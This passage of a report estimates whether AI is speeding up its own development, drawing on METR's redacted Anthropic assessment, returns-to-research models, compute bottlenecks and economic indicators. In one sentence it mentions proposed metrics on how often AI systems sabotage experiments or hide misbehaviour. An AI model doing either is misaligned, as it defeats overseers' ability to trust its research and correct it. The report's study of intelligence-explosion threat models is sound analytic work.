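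Readers cannot examine most of that evidence. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of what METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and much of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full, he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

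Bot Mutiny lists further limits. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between improving models and making them safe. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also disclosed that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

The two main findings therefore deserve different degrees of confidence, because outsiders can redraw the chart of scores and argue about the slope, as dprkay did, but have to take the attribution to AI largely on trust. METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate AI's share, and the growth in code per person makes a large share plausible, but neither fact shows whether it was 80 per cent or 50.

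### Google DeepMind's steady pace

A few weeks before METR's assessment, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of the company's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and investment in the organisation.

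This is the best evidence that a company can hand most of its coding to AI without progressing faster. It does not contradict METR's assessment, which covered only Anthropic. METR's estimate was lower, at 1.4, when it included every developer's models, as one would expect if some companies had sped up much more than others. The two indexes may also contain different tests, so the difference between a steady line on one and a steeper line on the other may not match the difference in rates of progress.

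Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now leads Google DeepMind, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The situation may have changed since the October report, or he may have meant something else. A company that releases models more often will seem to be progressing faster, but if each model is a smaller improvement, its index will still rise at the old rate. Until Google DeepMind publishes newer scores, the measured index is better evidence than an executive's testimony.

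Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do. He says he uses little from Anthropic because it has not released equally detailed data. Outsiders therefore know less about the everyday use of AI at Anthropic, the company with the largest measured acceleration.

### Choosing which experiments to run

Most of these estimates assume that AI only helps people carry out work faster. In April Anthropic said that the acceleration was concentrated in carrying out engineering work, with less effect on research judgement. If AI also became better than people at deciding what to try, its choices would produce more progress from the same computing power, and the conversion from uplift would miss that gain.

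*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model under test designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments every time, so differences in coding skill could not affect the result. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human attempts, and AI models' efficiency on the test had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

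In the formula above, such a gain has the same effect as extra chips. With a labour exponent of 0.4, computing power has an exponent of 0.6, so making every experiment 2.3 times as efficient would multiply the pace of research by 2.3^0.6, or about 1.65, even if nobody worked any faster. This is an upper estimate of what *TasteVal* implies for a real company, because the experts were not necessarily as good as Anthropic's own researchers, who know which of its experiments have already failed, and because a company's most important decisions involve training runs far larger than any test can include. But the result weakens the argument that a shortage of computing power must cancel most of the benefit of faster coding.

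### Records that would separate the causes

An investigator without METR's access would need companies to publish more. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics of how far AI has automated AI research and what the effects are. Some concern oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour. The metrics in the table bear more directly on the cause of an acceleration.

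| Metric | What it could help establish | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that compare people, AI and mixed teams | Uplift on research tasks | Results depend on the tasks and on how skilled the people are |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Whether software is improving faster, apart from larger training runs | A new method that people devised would look the same |
| Staff surveys | Which kinds of work AI helps with most | People overestimate the benefit |
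| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI influences what the company researches | Staff may not know how far they relied on it |
| Researchers' time, logged by software | Whether people have moved from coding to other work | They may move because priorities changed |
| Number and seniority of researchers | Whether hiring explains the change | A company may cut staff to save money |
| Division of compute among activities | Whether more of it goes to running AI inside the company | Agents may do a lot of work of little value |
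| Compute as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour | The share also rises when chips become dearer |

Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together, because each can change for several reasons. For example, a company's software efficiency might begin to improve twice as fast while its number of researchers grows as usual. If its researchers also spend much less time coding and more of its compute goes to AI agents, automation is a likely cause. If neither has changed, a new training method is more likely. Logs of working time would also narrow Kwa's estimate, since each elasticity in his table implies a different share of time spent on code.

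Several of these records already exist. Anthropic gave METR data on headcount, training compute, agent spending and surveys, and Chan and colleagues think companies can track headcount, the division of compute and compute's share of spending relatively easily. They suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Totals would reveal less about any one company's methods, which Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect, but they could also hide an acceleration at a single company.

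## Testing whether the acceleration can sustain itself

AI may have doubled the speed of Anthropic's progress without starting an intelligence explosion. If better tools make research twice as fast and nothing else changes, progress continues at a constant, faster rate. In an explosion, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, even if nobody adds researchers or chips. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's acceleration over the next twelve months, but new staff and chips can keep an acceleration going that long even if it could not sustain itself.

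### Returns to research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine an AI researcher that writes one paper a month on a fixed set of computers. Two papers make its software twice as efficient, so the same computers can then run two researchers. The easiest discoveries come first, so the next doubling takes more papers. If it takes six, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If each later doubling also takes three-quarters as long as the one before, the calculated efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

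The difference between these cases is the returns to research, r, which is how many times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort:

software level = constant × (cumulative research)^r

To double the software level, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. If AI does all the research, twice as much gets done each month after a doubling, so

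time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and when r is 0.8, it takes 1.19 times as long. The table shows the time needed if the first doubling takes four months.

| Growth in software level | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 32 times | 29 | 20 | 16 |
| 1,024 times | 98 | 40 | 25 |
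| About 1 million times | 655 | 80 | 33 |
| Infinity | never | never | 37 |

The paths separate slowly. After three doublings, the one heading for infinity is less than four months ahead of the one that is slowing down. Fast early progress doesn't show that progress is accelerating, either. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling took one month and r were 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year, even though each doubling would take longer than the last.

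In practice, r cannot stay above 1 for ever, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of computers can do. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate that there is room for another 6 to 16 factors of ten of improvement. Even the lower figure is a million-fold gain, which would take 33 of the 37 months in the table. They guess that a software intelligence explosion would have a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten.

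### Published estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from the work of people, by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast the effort behind it grew. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a standard formula from growth economics:

growth rate of efficiency = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Here A is efficiency, E is research effort and θ is a constant. β measures how much harder progress becomes as A rises, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and r is λ/β. If AI does all the research on fixed computers, E is proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). The growth rate rises over time only if λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1.

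The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers test every proposed change and record how much stronger the program becomes, so Epoch AI could measure effort by the number of tests and convert each gain in strength into an equivalent amount of computing. It estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which puts the estimate only slightly more than one standard error below the threshold of 1. Estimates for other fields, including some that Eth and Davidson collected or calculated, vary widely.

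| Field | Central estimate of r | Measure of research effort |
|---|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | 0.25 to 0.32 | Economy-wide research |
| Stockfish | 0.83 | Tests of proposed changes |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within set limits) | 1.1 | Authors of papers |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | Authors of papers |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Authors of papers |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 3.5 | Authors of papers |
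| Algorithms in general | About 4 | Programming jobs and computing degrees |

Epoch AI had only one average rate of improvement for each of the four fields where it counted authors, and none of the four estimates is significantly above 1. The range for computer vision is 0.8 to 2.4. The computer-vision figures also measure the computation needed to train an AI, whereas an explosion on fixed hardware depends on the computation needed to run a finished one.

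Eth and Davidson began with a range of 1 to 4 for r in AI software. They went above most estimates because better training combines with better prompting and tools, and because efficiency figures leave out new abilities. They then halved the range to 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year and researchers in a software-only explosion would not. If the first doubling took four months, an r of 2 would mathematically take the software level to infinity in 14 months, while with an r of 0.5 each doubling would take twice as long as the last. Their range therefore leaves open whether an explosion would happen.

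### A calculation for the AI of 2026

These estimates assume that AI has replaced human researchers, which it has not. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a condition that also applies while people and AI share the research. They ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing.

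By their estimate, a 1 per cent gain in software efficiency adds 0.065 points to a model's score on Epoch's capability index. If each point makes research 15 per cent more productive, that gain adds about 1 per cent to research effort. With returns to research of 1, this is just enough to produce another 1 per cent gain in software efficiency, so the threshold is 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the threshold if switching between them had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

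To see whether AI had reached the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. If AI gave engineers no uplift at that time, the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff later reported works out at about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but was getting stronger.

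That conclusion is fragile. They set returns to research at 1 because software efficiency and research effort had both been tripling every year. But they also list a newer estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when improvements after pretraining are counted. If effort still tripled, returns would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent they observed. On the other hand, with the labour exponent of 0.4 used earlier, a fourfold uplift raises research effort only 1.7-fold, or about 3.5 per cent per point. An average over 16 points may also understate the gain from the latest point.

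Company accounts could provide a check that does not depend on what staff believe. Cunningham and colleagues derive from earlier research that a model one point better is worth as much as having 16 to 35 per cent more copies of the old one. If a company spends its money where it is most useful, the share of research spending that goes on running AI shows how much the research depends on AI. To reach 15 per cent per point, that share would have to be between half and nearly all of the research budget. No company publishes this figure. OpenAI said in July that internal coding agents' share of its research computing had grown 100-fold in six months, but the size of the share cannot be worked out from its growth alone.

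In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors called the effect of better models on the speed of research the most uncertain part of the analysis. They described their figures as a first draft and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that the need for chips to run experiments would hold back automated research, because a much larger workforce would still have to share the same computing power. Chan and colleagues agree that this bottleneck could weaken the acceleration, but still expect some speed-up.

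The severity of the bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution, this time between labour and computing power. The table shows how research effort changes when only labour increases, if the two inputs start out equally important.

| Increase in labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
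| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, adding AI researchers can at most double the amount of research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that when the elasticity is below 1, software alone can explode only if discoveries get easier as software improves. If they did, a fixed team of people could also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. When the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires only that r be above 1. When it is exactly 1, r multiplied by the labour exponent must exceed 1, so with an exponent of 0.4, r would have to be above 2.5.

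To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing became cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. If computing power can easily replace people, the companies should have bought much more of it per employee. They did, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58. But leading models also grew so much that an experiment close to the size of the best model became more expensive, even though each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

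The data cannot show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year. A constant error in the ratio would have little effect on the results, but the result for large experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

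Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed set of chips can run more experiments. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could experiment at that scale. This reply works if experiments can stay the same size, but not if they have to keep up with the best models, because the same efficiency gains make those models larger in effect and the number of full-scale experiments doesn't change.

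Their better reply is that researchers can learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop unpromising runs early and choose better experiments, as Claude Opus 5.5 did on the *TasteVal* tests. But a fixed thousand-fold saving gives research only a one-time boost. To remove the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

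Small experiments may also miss discoveries that matter only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs more than small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would eventually stop helping until the company bought more chips. But companies may have found these improvements mainly because they were building ever larger models, and might have found other kinds if chips had been scarce.

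The time needed to train each model could also slow the acceleration. Eth and Davidson suggest using part of any gain in training efficiency to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company can make the next run a third as long and use the remaining tenfold gain to improve the model. They think training time is more likely to delay an explosion than to prevent one.

Better evidence on whether computing power can substitute for researchers would be fairly cheap to collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either one alone would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, Erdil and Barnett are probably right.

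### Feedback that starts unnoticed or soon stops

AI progress could begin to sustain itself before anyone sees it speed up. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adapts the reproduction number that epidemiologists use for the spread of disease:

reproduction number = share of the gain that reaches the next system × potential gain ÷ rate at which research gets harder

When the number is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI, and when it is below 1, the effect dies away. Suppose, as an invented example, that the potential gain is 3 and the hardening rate is 2. If 60 per cent of the gain survives testing, training and release, the number is 0.9 (3 × 0.6 ÷ 2). If the company reviews the AI's work more efficiently and 80 per cent survives, the number rises to 1.2, although the AI is no more capable than before.

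When the reproduction number is just above 1, the extra growth is too slow to distinguish from ordinary progress. It also can't build up faster than new systems appear. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and six months between generations, the effect of an improvement would take nearly two years to double, however many researchers the company had. A company that spends heavily on chips and staff can progress very quickly even with a reproduction number below 1. Burtsev concludes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplifying feedback.

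Examining companies one at a time could also miss a self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published methods and tools. Neither could sustain the acceleration alone, but together they could, because their combined reproduction number is 1.1.

Feedback above the threshold may not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of model development than others. If training consists of two necessary steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one, making that step ten times as efficient makes the whole process 1.8 times as efficient. Making it a million times as efficient would still not quite double the overall efficiency. During such a spurt, an observer would see AI speeding up its own development,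 as in the early stages of an intelligence explosion.

### The exponent test

An observer could avoid estimating each link and look directly at how progress behaves. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, propose measuring how the rate of improvement changes with the level already reached:

rate of improvement = a × (level)^p

If *p* is 1, growth is exponential. If *p* stays above 1, the level reaches infinity at a finite date. The level never reaches infinity if *p* stays at 1 or below while *a* remains bounded. The simple hyperbola described at the start has a *p* of 2. In the model behind the table of doublings, *p* equals 2 − 1/*r*, so *p* is 1.17 when *r* is 1.2 and 0.75 when *r* is 0.8.

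Suppose an AI system improves by 2 units a month at level 10 and by 4.5 units a month at level 20. The level has doubled and the rate has grown 2.25-fold, so the exponent p is log 2.25 ÷ log 2, or about 1.17. If the second rate had been 4 units a month, p would have been 1, which means exponential growth, so an error of half a unit a month in measuring that rate would be enough to make exponential growth look like a singularity.

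With a longer series, the observer plots the logarithm of the rate against the logarithm of the level over a moving window, and the slope of the best-fitting line is p. Jafari and colleagues count p as above 1 only if it is still above 1 after they subtract a margin for error. They want scores from fixed, published tests, repeated on a separate set of tests, along with records of computing power, electricity, data and capital. The record should also include failed training runs, because leaving them out would make progress look smoother and faster than it was.

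The value of p can change with the choice of scale, although they say it stays the same if someone rescales the individual test scores. If a capability index rises by 15 points every year, its rate of increase is constant and p is 0. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability as the exponential of the index, which gives the same models a p of 1. An observer therefore needs a scale with a natural meaning. Compute efficiency is a reasonable choice, because a doubling means the same thing in any year.

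Jafari and colleagues also give a formula for how many measurements the test needs. For a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a p above 1, it is roughly

measurements = 6.2 × noise² ÷ ((p − 1)² × spread²)

where noise is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the rate and spread is that of the level. Suppose the measured rates are typically wrong by a factor of 1.65, which is a noise of 0.5, and the level rises 32-fold during the test, which is a spread of about 1. Detecting a p of 1.17 would then take about 56 independent measurements. On the path where r is 1.2, software improves 32-fold in 16 months, so the observer would need a new measurement every nine days. A company that released one major model a quarter would provide five or six. A p of 2 would need only a handful, so the test could reveal a violent explosion quickly but would probably miss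 one that was just strong enough to sustain itself.

Real data may be noisier still. In the earlier example of testing for a change of slope, the index rose by 3.75 points a quarter and each score had a typical error of 3 points. The difference between two scores therefore has a typical error of 4.2 points, which is larger than the quarterly gain. In some quarters AI would appear to get worse, and a negative rate has no logarithm. Measuring over whole years would reduce the noise but leave very few data points. Errors in the level also tend to pull the estimated p towards zero, so a result below 1 from a short series is weak evidence that no explosion is under way.

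Even a reliable p above 1 would not show that AI was the cause. A company that bought chips at an ever faster rate could produce the same curve even if people did all the research. To account for this, Jafari and colleagues estimate the separate contributions of computing power, data and energy, which requires the companies' own records.

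## Looking for the change in economic data

Outsiders cannot see most of the company records that would show whether AI is speeding up its own development. Economic statistics are public, they cover other industries too, and no AI company controls how officials compile them. They would eventually show whether AI was transforming the whole economy, but they are published late, and an ordinary investment boom could equally produce several of the early signs.

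### The order in which signs would appear

Share prices and interest rates could move first, because investors react to what they expect. Investment would also rise early, since companies have to build data centres before they can run AI in them. AI companies' revenue would follow as customers started paying. Productivity would rise once those customers had reorganised their work, and national output would grow faster only after many of them had done so. If machines eventually did most of the work, most income would go to the owners of capital.

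Wages could rise or fall. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which workers produce the data that trains their replacements. If every task is eventually automated, wages in the model rise at first and then stagnate, even while output grows explosively. Young workers may be affected before average pay changes. In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread job losses, but a 19 per cent "AI employment gap" for young workers.

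### Nordhaus's tests

The best-known attempt to look for a singularity in economic data is William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), which he first circulated as a working paper in 2015. He defined an economic singularity as a boundary that information technology crosses, after which growth rises rapidly.

In his model, everything depends on whether machines can replace people or only assist them. If they only assist, a shortage of people eventually limits output however many machines there are. If they can replace people, output can grow in proportion to capital alone:

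growth rate = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − wear and tear

Suppose people invest 40 per cent of output, each unit of capital produces 0.3 units of output a year, and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year. Growth is then 7 per cent a year. If better technology doubles what each unit of capital produces, growth rises to 19 per cent, and it keeps rising as long as the technology improves.

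The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) lists six indicators from the published paper. One is substitutability, which economists can infer from prices and spending. If computing gets cheaper and buyers use so much more of it that its share of spending rises, computing is replacing other things. Nordhaus saw little sign of this in what households bought.

Capital's share of income gives a less direct measure of the same thing. With an elasticity of substitution of e,

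capital income ÷ labour income = constant × (capital ÷ labour)^(1 − 1/e)

If capital starts with 40 per cent of income and then grows tenfold while labour stays the same, capital's share rises to 68 per cent when the elasticity of substitution between the two is 2, and falls to 6 per cent when it is 0.5. A rising capital share therefore suggests that machines are replacing people, although weaker unions or less competition between firms could also raise it.

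Nordhaus also looked for faster productivity growth and for a shift within capital towards computers and software, which should come to dominate if they drive growth. He expected capital to grow faster than output too, but the Stanford researchers dropped that test because the ratio of capital to output could move either way. It may rise while companies build a lot of AI hardware that doesn't yet produce much, then fall once each machine produces more. In the example above, it falls from 3.3 to 1.7 just as growth takes off. The remaining indicator is productivity growth that the national accounts miss, and nobody publishes regular estimates of it.

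| Indicator | Did it point towards a singularity for Nordhaus? | Reading in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines easily replace labour | No | No regular estimate |
| Productivity growth rises | No | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, slowly | Still rising |
| Capital grows faster than output | No | Dropped as ambiguous |
| Information capital's share rises | Yes, slowly | Rising, for equipment back to early-2000s levels |
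| Unmeasured productivity grows | No | No regular estimate |

Nordhaus extended the trends in the two positive indicators and estimated that they would take about a century to reach the levels that a singularity implies. He concluded that a singularity was not near.

Both positive indicators have since moved further in the same direction. Labour's share of US business output fell to 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). But capital's share was already rising before generative AI existed. Information-processing equipment has only regained the share of business equipment it had in the early 2000s, around the time of the dot-com boom, and no singularity followed that boom.

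The Stanford tracker adds further series, such as electricity generation and real interest rates, and rates twelve in all. For each one, the researchers model how it behaved up to 2019, then simulate where it might be now if it had stayed around its 2010 level. A reading above 95 per cent of the simulations counts as strong evidence of a transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th percentiles as mild. In July 2026 two readings were strong, four were mild and six were neutral. Chance alone would produce about 0.6 strong and 1.8 mild readings. However, the two strong ones, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, had been rising for years. Because the simulations assume no trend after 2010, a series can be rated strong just because it kept rising at its old pace. Growth in output and productivity, which would change most in a singularity, was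 neutral, and the researchers saw "no decisive evidence".

### What interest rates should do

Interest rates could give an earlier warning because they depend on what people expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise sharply if investors expect AI to transform the economy or to destroy humanity. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have even less. Borrowers must then offer more to attract savings. The simplest version is a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule:

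real interest rate = impatience + growth ÷ σ

Here σ measures how willing people are to move their spending from one year to another. With impatience at 1 per cent and σ at 1, growth of 1 per cent a year gives a real interest rate of 2 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent. The risk of extinction works like extra impatience, so a 5 per cent chance of it each year would add about 5 percentage points to the rate.

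Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and economists' forecasts for up to 89 countries. They found that real rates rose when expected growth rose. In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They wrote that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

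#### Why rates might stay low

The argument is weaker if people are very unsure how AI will affect them, because someone who might become rich or might lose their job has a reason to save in case things go badly. Chow and colleagues include this in a fuller formula, which subtracts the variance of growth divided by 2σ² from the interest rate. If σ is 1 and expected growth rises from 2 to 7 per cent, the interest rate rises by 5 percentage points under the simple rule. Uncertainty would cancel that rise if the standard deviation of growth increased from almost nothing to about 32 percentage points.

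That is a lot of uncertainty, but less would be enough if people fear disaster more strongly than the formula assumes. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) estimate that growth of about 7 per cent a year, with substantial risk, would justify the technology companies' spending on AI. Yet the safe interest rate in their model rises by only about half a percentage point. Investors could therefore expect an enormous boom without much effect on government bond yields.

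Whether the prospect of transformative AI raises or lowers interest rates also depends on who will own the gains, and nobody can check assumptions about that yet. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) explains that rates could fall because AI may enrich people who own shares, while the households whose saving determines the price of safe bonds expect to have less. An earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), gave the opposite result. It assumed that richer households would control more of the AI labour, and found that rates would rise substantially before the technology arrived.

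Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. Chow and colleagues accept a related exception. If AI keeps inventing goods that people badly want, an extra dollar may be worth as much to them in a rich future as it is today, so they will keep saving. They will also keep saving if they care only about being richer than their neighbours. Neither exception applies if people expect AI to cause extinction.

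Andrews and Farboodi measured US government bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and were still lower about six weeks later. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

Chow and colleagues' simple rule predicts a rise in interest rates. The falls that Andrews and Farboodi found could mean that investors came to expect slower growth in consumption, or thought extinction or unlimited abundance less likely. Investors may also have expected AI to improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi can't tell which explanation is right. Their results are good evidence that investors take AI seriously, but also make it much harder to infer expected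 growth from the level of interest rates.

#### The present level

Ten-year US real rates were around 2 per cent for most of 2025, far below the 31 per cent in the example. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated them as neutral in June 2026 and as mild evidence in July, when they were "elevated but not decisively outside of the historical distribution". Rates can also be high for reasons other than AI. Daily Sabah's *US economy grows at 3.4% in Q3, beating estimates* (2026) reports inflation of 3.6 per cent in September, a surge in energy prices caused by the war with Iran, and the Federal Reserve's first rate increase in three years. A small rise in rates therefore provides almost no evidence about AI, although real rates of 10 per cent would be much harder to attribute to such causes.

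### Why the figures arrive late

The US government publishes its first estimate of output about a month after each quarter ends, and then revises it. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent. Four weeks later the Bureau raised this to 4.3 per cent. Its second estimate for the second quarter was 1.5 per cent, and its third was 2.2 per cent. These revisions are about as large as the change facing an observer who is looking for a one-point rise in growth.

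Statisticians also struggle to value improvements that nobody pays extra for. Suppose a company spends $1,000 a year on translation and switches to an AI tool that does the same job for $10. If statisticians treat this as the same service at a lower price, real output doesn't change. If they treat the tool as a different product, output appears to fall by $990, although the company has lost nothing. When people use a free chatbot for advice they would once have paid for, the accounts may not count the advice at all. AI could therefore do a growing share of useful work while measured output rose slowly or even fell.

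#### The productivity J-curve

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described another cause of delay, which they called the productivity J-curve. A company that adopts a new technology has to redesign its work, retrain its staff and build new software. This work is an investment, but the accounts leave much of it out, so the people doing it seem to produce nothing. Later the investment raises output, and productivity seems to rise without a cause. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a letter J.

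Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units a year. The next year, five of them spend all their time reorganising the company around AI, and the rest produce 95 units. The year after that, all 100 go back to ordinary work and produce 108 units.

| Year | Units sold | Value of reorganising | Measured productivity growth | Growth with reorganising included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | 95 | 5 | −5% | 0% |
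| 2 | 108 | 0 | 13.7% | 8% |

The accounts first understate the gain and then overstate it. If the company had always kept five workers on reorganisation, measured growth would not be distorted, so the dip comes from the increase in this hidden investment. This could be a serious problem during a fast takeoff, because if a much better model came out every few months, companies might start a new reorganisation before they had benefited from the last one. Measured productivity could then stay low for as long as the work spent on reorganisation kept growing.

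People who have promised a boom can also use the J-curve to present weak productivity as a sign that one is coming. Testing the J-curve requires separate evidence that companies are investing in reorganisation, and a date by which the gains should appear.

Brynjolfsson thinks they have begun to. Fortune (2026) reports that in February 2026 he estimated US productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 per cent, nearly double the previous decade's average of 1.4 per cent, and wrote that the economy was moving from investment to a "harvest phase". Part of his evidence was that officials had cut their figure for jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, which meant that fewer people had produced the same output. But about 159 million Americans are on payrolls, so the revision adds only a quarter of a percentage point to productivity growth, and most of the increase must have come from elsewhere.

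AI probably did not supply the rest. By mid-2025 people were using generative AI in 5.7 per cent of working hours, up from 4.1 per cent in late 2024, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. If the share rose by 3 percentage points over 2025, AI would have had to make those additional hours about 43 per cent more productive to account for the extra 1.3 points of productivity growth. Some tasks may have gained that much, but it is a high average for a technology that people mostly used for help with writing and finding information.

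### How long a change in growth takes to show

Even with perfect and immediate data, ordinary ups and downs would hide a small change. Suppose that an economy grows by 3 per cent a year on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and that one year's luck does not affect the next. After n years at a new rate, the average has a standard error of 1.5 ÷ √n. If an observer waits until the average is two standard errors above 3 per cent, the time required is

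years = (2 × 1.5 ÷ extra growth)²

| New growth rate | Years until the average case passes the test | Years for an 80 per cent chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 36 | 73 |
| 4% | 9 | 18 |
| 5% | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| 6% | 1 | 2 |

Raising the extra growth from one percentage point to three cuts the time needed to detect it from nine years to one. National statistics are therefore good at detecting an explosion only once it is well under way.

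Growth might also rise gradually. Suppose it is half a percentage point above normal in the first year and the excess doubles every year, so that growth goes from 3.5 per cent to 4, 5 and 7. The average passes the test in the fourth year. By then the economy is growing more than twice as fast as usual, and in the next year it will grow by 11 per cent. The observer gets a warning before Christiano's one-year doubling of output, but only after most of the years of modest growth have passed.

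### The readings of late 2026

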